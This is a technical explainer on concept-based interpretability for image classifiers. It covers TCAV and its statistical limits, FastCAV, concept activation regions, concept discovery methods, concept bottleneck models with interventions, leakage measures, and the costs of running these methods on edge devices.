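The researchers halve the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. Halving the usual 5% means $t$ must exceed about 2.69, so this concept passes. With a standard deviation of 0.4, $t$ would be 1.98 and the concept would fail. In their experiments, the test removed a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

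Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2, even an average of 0.53 passes. A meaningless concept set can pass too, because its pictures differ from the average picture by accident, and this difference recurs in every run because only the comparison pictures change. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) describe the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors. That comparison gives a better idea of how large an accidental score can be.

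### What the first experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and the later Inception V3. As expected, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. "Female" was highly relevant to "apron", although neither network had been given gender labels. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested.

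These results are plausible, but nobody knows the correct scores for such networks, so the researchers also built a test where the answer is approximately known. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on data with different proportions of wrong captions. A network that relies on the caption should fail when the caption is missing, so accuracy on pictures without captions indicates whether each network used the caption or the image.

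For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty crowd workers also looked at saliency maps from two of these networks and judged how important the picture and the caption were. They answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a caption is easy to tell apart from the rest of a picture, so the experiment does not show that TCAV can separate properties as closely related as a ragged border and an irregular colour.

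In a medical test, the network graded diabetic eye disease on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the score pointed to a likely cause of that error.

### Why the score is 0 or 1 before a linear layer

On a network designed for a small device, the TCAV score can lose most of its information. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove this for any layer that only a linear layer follows. The logit is then $z_c = w_c\cdot a + b_c$, and its gradient is the weight vector $w_c$ for every picture:

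$$S_c(a) = w_c\cdot v \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{TCAV} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w_c\cdot v > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the logit is a linear function of the activations, the derivative is the same for every picture, so either all pictures count as positive or none do. In the two-activation example, replacing the logit with $z = 2a_2 - a_1$ makes the derivative 1.0 for every picture and raises the TCAV score from 0.75 to 1.

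The example network has one linear layer after average pooling, so the result applies to its 576 pooled features. Averaging is also linear, so the result applies to the last feature map as well. The standard version of the network has a non-linear function between its two linear layers, so scores between 0 and 1 are possible at the pooled features but not at the input to the final layer.

The product $w_c\cdot v$ is still useful because its size shows how strongly the class weights favour the concept direction, which the score of 0 or 1 does not show. Computing it takes 576 multiply-adds for each concept and class, and requires no gradients or pictures of the class. A developer can compute the product once, before installing the network. On the device, only the concept score $v\cdot a$ changes from picture to picture, and it takes little computation.

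Together the two numbers split a logit exactly. If $v$ has length 1,

$$w_c\cdot a = (w_c\cdot v)(v\cdot a) + \text{the part perpendicular to } v$$

In the linear example, a picture with activations (3, 5) has a logit of 7. The average picture without a ragged border has activations (2, 2) and a logit of 2. Their concept scores are 5.8 and 2.8, and $w_c\cdot v$ is 1.0, so the concept direction accounts for 3.0 of the 5-point difference in logits. That 3.0 can be attributed to the ragged border only if the vector represents that property alone.

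The collapse concerns logits. Some researchers take the derivative of the class probability $P_c$ instead, which depends on all the classes:

$$\nabla P_c\cdot v = P_c\Big(w_c\cdot v - \sum_j P_j\,(w_j\cdot v)\Big)$$

With three or more classes, the sign can now differ between pictures because the probabilities $P_j$ differ. With two classes, the sign is the same for every picture, so the score is again 0 or 1.

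### Pattern-based vectors and FastCAV

The normal to a classifier's boundary is the direction that best separates two groups, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose the first activation, $a_1$, is the concept plus some noise, and the second, $a_2$, is the same noise alone. Subtracting $a_2$ from $a_1$ cancels the noise, so an ideal classifier has a normal proportional to (1, −1). But adding the concept changes only $a_1$. If the logit is $2a_2$, the concept has no effect on it, yet the derivative along the classifier's unit normal is −1.41, which suggests that the concept lowers the logit.

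Pattern-based vectors avoid this error by describing how the activations change with the concept label. For pictures labelled "with" or "without" the concept, the vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the noise example, this vector is (1, 0), and the derivative is correctly zero. Aslam and colleagues use such a vector, which they call SignalCAV.

FastCAV reaches the same direction from a different starting point. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the average of all pictures, $\mu_{all}$, from the average of the concept pictures, $\mu_c$. With $n_c$ concept pictures and $n_r$ random pictures whose average is $\mu_r$, this gives

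$$\mu_c-\mu_{all} = \frac{n_r}{n_c+n_r}\,(\mu_c-\mu_r)$$

The fraction affects only the vector's length, which FastCAV then scales to 1. The vector's direction also provably matches that of a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, under strong assumptions, including that the activations in both groups spread equally in every direction.

On server processors, FastCAV was on average 46.4 times as fast as the SVM, and up to 63.6 times. For ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, with 100,352 activations, computing one vector took 0.3 seconds instead of 13.8. The gain should matter less for 576 pooled features, where training an SVM is already fast. But averages are simple enough to compute on a device. A microcontroller could learn a new concept by adding each example's pooled features to a running total. One such total would take about 2.3 kB of memory with 32-bit numbers.

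The two methods had similar accuracy overall. Averaged over ResNet-50's layers, FastCAV separated concept pictures from random ones 89% of the time and the SVM 87%. In 2.8% of all cases, they differed by more than 25 percentage points, with FastCAV ahead in 1.8% and the SVM in 1%. In one layer of a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the SVM reached 95% and FastCAV 55%, barely better than guessing. A developer should therefore check the accuracy of every vector rather than rely on the average.

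On chest X-rays, FastCAV took 0.006 seconds per vector on average, against 0.44 for an SVM and 6.4 for sparse logistic regression, another linear classifier. All three methods separated the medical concepts with about 72% accuracy, well below the figures for ordinary textures. The FastCAV paper recommends at least 60 examples per concept, based on tests with three networks.

### Concept activation regions

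Some concepts do not correspond to a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the activations for tigers lie around (1, 1), zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these groups from the rest, so a linear layer can recognise each animal. But no straight line puts tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other, so "striped" has no good CAV.

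Their method represents the concept as a region that may consist of several separate clusters. It starts from a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large when two points are close together, and compares the density of examples with the concept and without it:

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(a, a_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(a, a_i^{-})$$

A positive value means that pictures with the concept are more common nearby. In practice, a non-linear support vector machine sets the region's boundary using only some of the examples. TCAR, the counterpart of the TCAV score, is the share of a class's pictures that fall inside the region.

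Crabbé and van der Schaar tested both methods on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs, using 200 examples that had each concept and 200 that did not. The regions classified new examples substantially more accurately than linear boundaries, especially in later layers. They then compared each method's scores with the share of each class that people had labelled as having the concept. The correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

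The comparison favours TCAR because TCAR measures how often the concept is present in a class, as the human labels do, while TCAV tries to measure whether the concept raises the output. If a network detects yellow wings but doesn't use them to name the species, TCAR should be high for a yellow-winged bird, and a TCAV score showing no influence would be correct. The heartbeat network also had only two classes, so its TCAV scores could only be 0 or 1 if a single linear layer followed the tested layer.

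Regions also need more storage. With 400 examples and 576 features, the support vector machine may have to keep up to 230,400 numbers per concept, compared with 576 for a CAV. The extra flexibility is not always necessary. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear boundary in a network that predicted deaths from prostate cancer, and recognised the five standard cancer grades with 90% to 100% accuracy.

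### Discovering concepts without labels

All these methods miss any concept that nobody thought to collect examples of. Discovery methods instead look for recurring patterns in the activations and name them afterward. Ciravegna's *Concept-based Explainable AI* describes the results as clusters of similar samples that need not match any human-defined concept.

ACE (automatic concept-based explanations) first cuts pictures of one class into segments at several resolutions to find both small textures and whole parts. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the gaps with grey, and records the activations of a chosen layer. It then clusters similar segments and uses TCAV to rank the clusters by their importance to the class. In the original set-up, each picture yields up to 145 segments, so 50 pictures need up to 7,250 forward passes.

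Schmalwasser and colleagues ran ACE on Inception V3 with both FastCAV and an SVM. For "lionfish", ACE found 22 relevant concepts with FastCAV and 24 with the SVM. The counts were 19 and 18 for "zebra", and 24 and 22 for "police van". The top lionfish concept was striped patches in both runs, with scores of 0.78 and 0.73. The choice of vector therefore made little difference in this test. The test does not show that the discovered groups are the right ones, because both runs cut up and grouped the pictures in the same way.

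An enlarged segment on a grey background looks unlike the network's training pictures, which may distort its activations. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues presented in 2023, uses rectangular crops instead. It stacks their activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop, and approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$A \approx UW, \qquad U\ge 0,\; W\ge 0$$

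Each row of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Suppose three crops have activations (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 6). The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) reproduce them exactly, with amounts (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the second crop contains one unit of each concept. Because no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other, which tends to make them resemble parts. Factorizing MobileNetV3's activations this way again requires setting the negative ones to zero first.

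To measure each concept's importance, CRAFT varies the amounts in $U$ at random, runs the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations and records how much of the variation in the output each concept causes. If a concept mixes several patterns, the method repeats the factorisation on its crops at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues found that the explanations significantly helped people in two of three test scenarios. The example network does not need random variation because its last layer is linear, so a concept's contribution to the logit is its amount multiplied by the dot product of its direction and the class weights.

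A factorisation for one class usually gives a small number of concepts. Sparse autoencoders look for thousands across many classes. They build on an idea that Schmalwasser and colleagues also use, superposition, which holds that a network can store more features than it has units by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the activations into a much longer list of features $s$, and then tries to rebuild the activations from it:

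$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d s + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k s_k$$

The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises having many active features. A well-trained autoencoder represents each picture with a few features, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Pach and colleagues (2025) applied this method to CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and found features that responded more consistently to a single concept than CLIP's units did.

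Fel and colleagues showed in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can find different features, and reduced the problem by requiring the directions to stay close to real activations. Sparse autoencoders can also be too large for a small device. With 576 pooled features and eight times as many autoencoder features, $W_e$ alone has 2.65 million weights, which is more than the whole example network and too many for 2 MB of storage. To save space, a device could store only the rows for a few useful features, at 576 weights each.

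HU-MCD, which Grobrügge and colleagues presented at CVPR 2025, is designed to make discovered concepts easier to understand. It cuts images into segments with Segment Anything, a general-purpose network from Meta whose segments tend to follow the outlines of objects and parts. It then uses a masking method designed for convolutional networks, which limits the distortion from grey filling. It clusters the segments' activations and represents each cluster with a subspace, which is a set of directions and all their combinations. This allows a concept such as "wheel" to vary in several ways without splitting into separate concepts.

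If the network's last layer is linear, HU-MCD can divide the logit exactly among the concept subspaces and a remainder, and it bases its completeness score on this division. But the concepts themselves still depend on the segmentation and clustering.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who names the concept | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | pictures of one class | groups of segments with TCAV scores | a person who looks at the segments | thousands of forward passes, clustering, repeated TCAV tests |
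| CRAFT | crops from one class | directions, amounts and importance | a person who looks at the crops with the largest amounts | forward passes, matrix factorisation, repeated runs of the later layers |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations from a large picture collection | thousands of features, few active at once | a person or another model that compares strongly activating pictures | training a second network |
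| HU-MCD | pictures of one class | groups of segments, subspaces and contributions | a person who looks at the segments | Segment Anything, masked forward passes, clustering |

Developers would normally run these searches on a workstation or server and install only the resulting vectors on the device. A vector's name can still be wrong, because a group of pictures may share several properties, and the person who labels the group "stripes" may choose one that the network doesn't use.

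### Disagreement between layers

A concept can have a high TCAV score in one layer and a low one in the next. Nicolson and colleagues define two vectors as consistent if adding them to their respective layers has the same effect for every input. If $f$ computes the activations of a later layer from those of an earlier one, this requires

$$f(a_1+v_1) = a_2+v_2 \quad\text{for every picture}$$

If the function $f$ from one layer to the next is non-linear, adding $v_1$ in the earlier layer is generally not equivalent to adding any fixed $v_2$ in the later one. For instance, if $f$ is ReLU and $v_1$ is 1, an activation of 2 rises to 3 in both layers, but an activation of −2 rises to −1 in the earlier layer and stays at 0 in the later one. $v_2$ would have to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

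Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and do not conclude that CAVs are useless. Layers may differ because the network itself processes the concept differently in each. When Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked textures by how early and how well ResNet-50 learned them in training, "wave" came first in the first block of layers and 32nd in the last.

Aslam and colleagues propose testing only the pooled layer and using its score for the layers just before it. They measured agreement as 1 minus the average difference between TCAV scores, so 1 means identical scores. These are their results for ResNet-50, from the last convolutional block backwards:

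| Blocks before the pooled layer | Skin lesions, difference of averages | ImageNet, difference of averages | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.885 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

In the first row, only averaging separates the block from the pooled layer, so a difference of averages must give the same sign in both. The perfect agreement there is therefore not evidence about the network's behaviour. The other rows support the shortcut for skin lesions but not for ImageNet, where even the SVM's agreement falls to about one half. Testing the pooled layer reduced the total running time by a modest 13% to 32% on the same hardware, and the comparison did not benchmark edge devices.

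*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead merges the vectors from several layers into one global vector, and reports that the TCAV scores vary much less. The lower variation makes the result easier to read, but it may hide real differences between layers.

Position can cause a similar problem within a layer. A vector trained on a whole 7 × 7 feature map has separate entries for each position, so if the stripes are on the left in every example, the vector may represent "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues show that this happens and use such vectors to test whether a network's response depends on location. In the example network, average pooling discards position, which largely removes the problem.

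### Entangled concepts

Concepts that occur together in pictures tend to get similar vectors. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction. When the researchers moved an image generator's activations along the "necktie" vector, facial hair such as moustaches appeared too. A network that used only beards could therefore get a high TCAV score for neckties.

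Nicolson and colleagues found the same problem when they applied CAVs to a melanoma classifier, where entanglement made some of the results impossible to interpret. If ragged borders and irregular colours usually occur in the same lesions, a high score for one may be due to the other.

Pattern-based vectors do not solve this, because a difference of averages includes everything that tends to accompany the concept. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points this out for a property correlated with the real cause of a label. A classifier can sometimes learn to ignore the accompanying property, but it may also distort the direction to cancel noise.

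As one remedy, Kim and colleagues train relative CAVs, which separate a concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random pictures. They consider some similarity between vectors natural, since brown hair and black hair have something in common. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors with one another to check whether their similarities are expected.

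Researchers can also separate the vectors after fitting them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that the usual methods fit each vector independently, and proposes adjusting correlated vectors to make them more nearly perpendicular. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) overlap strongly. Removing from the second its part along the first leaves (0, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the first. The adjusted vector may still be wrong, because if the concepts really share features, the adjustment removes something that belongs to both.

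*ICON decomposition* argues that such remedies treat individual symptoms, because methods that analyse one concept at a time cannot isolate what that concept contributes beyond all the concepts correlated with it. The data also limit which concepts can be separated. If every necktie in the examples comes with a beard, no calculation on those pictures alone can tell the two apart, and someone has to find pictures of one without the other.

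Individual concept scores can be noisy even without entanglement. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports that in transformers, which divide their input into small pieces called tokens, many tokens that belonged to a concept scored no higher than tokens that did not. Only the highest scores separated the two groups clearly. A device that displays concept scores should therefore treat a middling score as uncertain.

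### Dependence on the examples

The pictures that define a concept also shape its vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept had low similarity when they came from different picture collections. Nicolson and colleagues found that changing the comparison set could also substantially alter what a vector meant in their melanoma test. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a vector built from pictures of chief executives, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because of the executives' suits and ties.

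Collecting examples under the same conditions as the device's own pictures should help, but it cannot remove random variation, part of which comes from the choice of random comparison pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a CAV from this source falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of comparison pictures, and their experiments on images, text, tables and mixed data support this result. Using four times as many comparison pictures therefore roughly halves the typical error from this source.

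Averages gave more stable vectors than classifiers when Schmalwasser and colleagues redrew the random pictures for ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. The average similarity between vectors was 0.82 for FastCAV and 0.19 for the SVM, where 1 means the same direction. The test kept the concept pictures fixed, so it didn't measure how much the vector would change with a different set of pictures of ragged borders.

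A stable vector does not guarantee a stable TCAV score, because the score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. If the true derivative is zero, using more pictures to estimate the vector brings the estimated derivative closer to zero, but it is still positive about half the time. The effect is worst before a linear layer, where all pictures in the class have the same derivative, so a tiny change in the vector can move the score from 0 to 1.

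The usual remedy is to average the scores of many vectors, each trained on a separate batch of pictures. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller batches make each vector less accurate. They use all the pictures for one vector and replace the count of positive signs with a smooth function:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of pictures, $S_i$ is the derivative for picture $i$, and $\tau_i$ is its standard error, which measures how much $S_i$ would vary with different examples. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Under the researchers' statistical model, each term is the probability that the true derivative is positive.

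This also makes the score more informative on the example network. With a standard error of 0.5, the score is 0.98 when $w_c\cdot v$ is 1.0 and 0.58 when it is 0.1. The lower score correctly reflects uncertainty about the sign, whereas ordinary TCAV would give 1. A high score still means only that the sign is reliable, so a developer also needs $w_c\cdot v$ to judge the strength of the effect.

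## Networks that decide through named concepts

A concept activation vector measures a property in a finished network, which may not use that property. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead made concept scores part of the decision. Their design has two parts. A concept encoder $g$ turns the picture $x$ into one score for each named concept, and a decision layer $f$ computes the output from these scores alone:

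$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

A developer can turn an ordinary image classifier into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match people's labels for that concept. After training, the network needs only the picture as input.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a bottleneck for skin lesions has two concepts, "ragged border" and "several colours", and computes the melanoma logit as

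$$z = 3\,s_{\text{border}} + 2\,s_{\text{colours}} - 2$$

A positive logit means melanoma. In one photograph, a hair lies across the edge of a harmless mole, and the encoder gives "ragged border" a score of 0.9 and "several colours" a score of 0.1. The logit is 2.7 + 0.2 − 2 = 0.9, so the network reports melanoma. A docter who notices the hair sets the border score to 0. The logit falls to −1.8, and the network now reports a harmless mole. This correction is called an intervention, and it only requires the device to recompute the decision layer.

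Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on a network that predicted the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3. The network based its prediction on scores for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Replacing two of these scores with the values that radiologists had recorded cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. An intervention changes only a score in the model, so it doesn't show what causes arthritis in the patient. For example, correcting the swelling score could improve the prediction even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

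*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions on pictures of fictional robots, whose class follows a known rule about their body parts. With the right list of concepts, a bottleneck classified 84.5% of the robots correctly on its own and 92.0% after every concept was corrected, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. When the list included only six of the ten foot shapes, the bottleneck classified 77% of robots with unlisted shapes correctly after every listed concept was corrected, compared with 92% of robots with listed shapes, because an intervention cannot supply a concept that is not on the list.

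The benefit of corrections also depends on their source. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's answers produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model's produced only 11%, because most of its mistakes were on the concept that needed correcting most often.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Joint training fits the encoder and the decision layer together:

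$$\min_{f,g}\sum_n\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_n)),\,y_n\big)+\lambda\sum_{j}L_C\big(g_j(x_n),\,c_{n,j}\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_n$ is the correct output for picture $n$ and $c_{n,j}$ is the label for concept $j$. The loss $L_Y$ penalises wrong decisions, $L_C$ penalises wrong concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_C$. At $\lambda = 0$ the concept labels have no effect on training, so the units need not match their names and the result is an ordinary network.

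Sequential training fits the encoder to the concept labels first and then fits the decision layer to the encoder's scores. Independent training also fits the encoder to the labels, but the decision layer learns from the true labels and meets the encoder's imperfect scores only in use. Koh and colleagues compared all three on the knee X-rays and on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour:

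| Training | What the decision layer learns from | Knee grade, root-mean-square error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | scores of a finished encoder | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | scores that adapt to the decision | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | unnamed units | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee data, but it lowered accuracy on the bird data by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Before any corrections, joint training did at least as well as the other two schemes. After all ten knee concepts were corrected, the independent model had the lowest error because its decision layer had learned from true values. A joint model with a very low $\lambda$ (0.01) got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its knee concepts. A developer who expects users to make corrections therefore has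 a reason to accept a model that is slightly less accurate before correction.

Training on concepts can also reduce a network's reliance on the background. When Koh and colleagues gave each bird species a typical background in training and changed it for the test, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the encoder is trained on it against many backgrounds.

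### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Labelling every training picture for every concept takes a lot of work. With a post hoc bottleneck, the developer avoids this by freezing a finished network and learning a direction for each named concept, often a concept activation vector, from a separate labelled collection. The developer then trains a new decision layer on the resulting concept scores.

A label-free bottleneck needs no dataset labelled with concepts. Park (2026) describes the usual procedure in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*. A language model writes a list of concepts, and a filter shortens it. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, rates how well each training picture fits each concept. A new layer on the frozen network learns to reproduce these ratings. A sparse linear layer, with most of its weights at zero, then makes the decision.

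High accuracy says little about whether the names in such a model are right. Suppose a network has two activations and the logit $z = 2a_2 - a_1$. A developer picks two arbitrary directions and calls their scores "ragged border" and "hair":

$$s_1 = a_1 + a_2, \qquad s_2 = a_1 - a_2, \qquad z = 0.5\,s_1 - 1.5\,s_2$$

The new decision layer reproduces the old logit exactly for every picture, although neither score is related to the concept it is named after. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if the activations vary in only $m$ independent directions and the original decision layer is linear, $m$ random concept directions are enough to recover its decisions. A long concept list therefore makes it easier to reach good accuracy with meaningless concepts.

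They also identify two ways in which directions with a real basis can mislead. First, concept examples from a different collection may look unlike the device's own pictures. A developer can check this by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. If it succeeds easily, the concept scores are less trustworthy. Second, CLIP's ratings contain systematic mistakes, such as always reporting "clouds" with "sky". These change what the layer learns, whereas random mistakes can cancel out over many pictures.

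### Concept embeddings

A single number per concept may be too little for an accurate decision. Concept embedding models use vectors instead. For each concept $j$, the network computes a vector $e_j^+$ for "present", a vector $e_j^-$ for "absent" and a probability $p_j$, and passes on the mixture

$$e_j = p_j\,e_j^{+} + (1-p_j)\,e_j^{-}$$

A correction sets $p_j$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training includes random corrections so that the decision layer learns to respond to them. But both vectors depend on the picture and can contain other information about it, which remains after the correction. With 16 numbers per vector, as in Park's experiments, the decision layer receives 1,792 numbers for the 112 bird concepts.

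### Accuracy in 2026

The latest comparisons distinguish soft scores (probabilities such as 0.9) from hard scores (0 or 1). In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) built all their supervised models on ResNet-50. The table gives the share of pictures that five of the networks classified correctly on CUB and on two collections whose concepts are object parts. The autoregressive model predicts concepts one after another, and the stochastic model estimates how they vary together.

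| Model | Passed to the decision layer | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive bottleneck | hard scores | 72% | 9% | 58% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | hard scores | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| Standard bottleneck | soft scores | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Concept embeddings | vectors | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| Ordinary network | unnamed activations | 73% | 77% | 89% |

In bird classification, a concept bottleneck now barely reduces accuracy. On PartImageNet, the hard models collapse because the dataset's 40 concepts cannot distinguish its 158 classes, while the soft models do well because of leakage.

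Park used the smaller ResNet-18 on the birds and measured accuracies of 67.3% with hard scores, 67.5% with soft scores and 69.6% with embeddings. Park's own model, which reached 72.4%, learns typical combinations of concepts, so confirming a black crown also raises the probability of a black throat. Five corrections raised its accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a hard bottleneck that treats concepts separately. These gains are probably optimistic, because CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so each correction also reveals information about the species.

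Models without human labels can also be accurate. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reports that its network was more accurate than an ordinary one with a sparse final layer on three of four image collections, and nearly as accurate on the fourth, CUB.

### The cost on a device

A concept bottleneck suits real-time use because its explanation is an intermediate result of the prediction. The device computes the concept scores before the decision, so it needs no backward pass or repeated forward passes to get them.

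Placing 20 concepts between the example network's 576 pooled features and its seven diagnoses creates two small layers with 11,687 parameters in total, compared with 4,039 for a direct layer. The two layers need 11,660 multiply-adds, or 0.02% of those in the forward pass, which would take an estimated 0.05 ms on the 216 MHz microcontroller. The explanation therefore adds very little time, but the prediction is no faster because the rest of the network still has to run first.

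Embeddings need more storage because computing two 16-number vectors for each of the 20 concepts takes about 369,000 weights. At one byte each, these weights would fill two thirds of the 548 kB of Flash that Dehghani and colleagues left for explanations.

Models that capture dependencies between concepts vary even more. For 100 concepts and 256 input features, Park's layer has 29,300 parameters and the stochastic layer has 1.32 million. On a desktop graphics card, correcting ten concepts in a batch of 512 pictures took 1.1 ms with Park's layer and 673 ms with the stochastic layer. Park did not time either layer on edge hardware.

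A label-free bottleneck whose frozen network is not CLIP needs CLIP only during training. Other designs run CLIP's image encoder on every picture, including *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to also produce concept heatmaps. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists the smaller of its two CLIP backbones at 110 million parameters, 43 times as many as the example network. At one byte per parameter, that backbone takes 110 MB, which fits on a phone but not on a microcontroller with 2 MB of Flash.

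### How unnamed information gets through

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information beyond its named concept and the decision uses that information. Suppose a bottleneck has only the concepts "ruler" and "hair", and four photographs contain neither. The decision layer computes $z = 50\,(s_{\text{ruler}} - s_{\text{hair}})$.

| Photograph | "ruler" score | "hair" score | Melanoma logit |
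|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma A | 0.08 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| Melanoma B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Mole C | 0.03 | 0.09 | −3.0 |
| Mole D | 0.05 | 0.11 | −3.0 |

Every score is well below 0.5, so the concept accuracy is perfect. All four diagnoses are also correct, although rulers and hairs are irrelevant to them, because the small differences between the scores encode the diagnosis. If a doctor confirms that there is no ruler and no hair, both scores become 0, every logit becomes 0, and the network's diagnosis is no better than chance.

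*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this effect with handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones through the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a dataset with every 4 and 5 removed. The true concept labels were therefore useless, and a model that relied on them would be right 50% of the time. The bottleneck model reached 69% accuracy, even though it was trained sequentially and its encoder had never seen which digits were odd. The encoder's concept scores varied with how close each picture lay to a concept's boundary, which depends on the digit's shape.

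Joint training further encourages leakage. In another test, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent properties were present, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network given the true labels of the two concepts scored 0.875, while the bottleneck scored 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two concept scores also predicted the missing property, at about 0.75 on the same scale.

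Missing concepts are likely in medicine. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the biopsy concepts don't include this. The model's score for tumour grade may also encode clues about the spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

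The effect is large on PartImageNet. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true yes-or-no labels of the 40 concepts, and it reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft models and embeddings reached 71% to 75%, so most of their accuracy must come from something other than the presence or absence of the named parts.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues compare what a predicted score reveals about the class with what the true concept reveals. In the form that Alshami and colleagues use, the concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ is

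$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y) - I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class, and the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing a score reduces it. In the ruler example, the true label is always "no ruler", so it gives no information about the class. The predicted "ruler" score is above 0.065 for both melanomas and below it for both moles, so knowing the score removes all the uncertainty, and the leakage is 1. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, tests whether a score contains too much information about other concepts.

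This formula considers one score at a time and can miss information that appears only when several are combined. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures all of them together, as the information that soft scores add once the hard concepts are known:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

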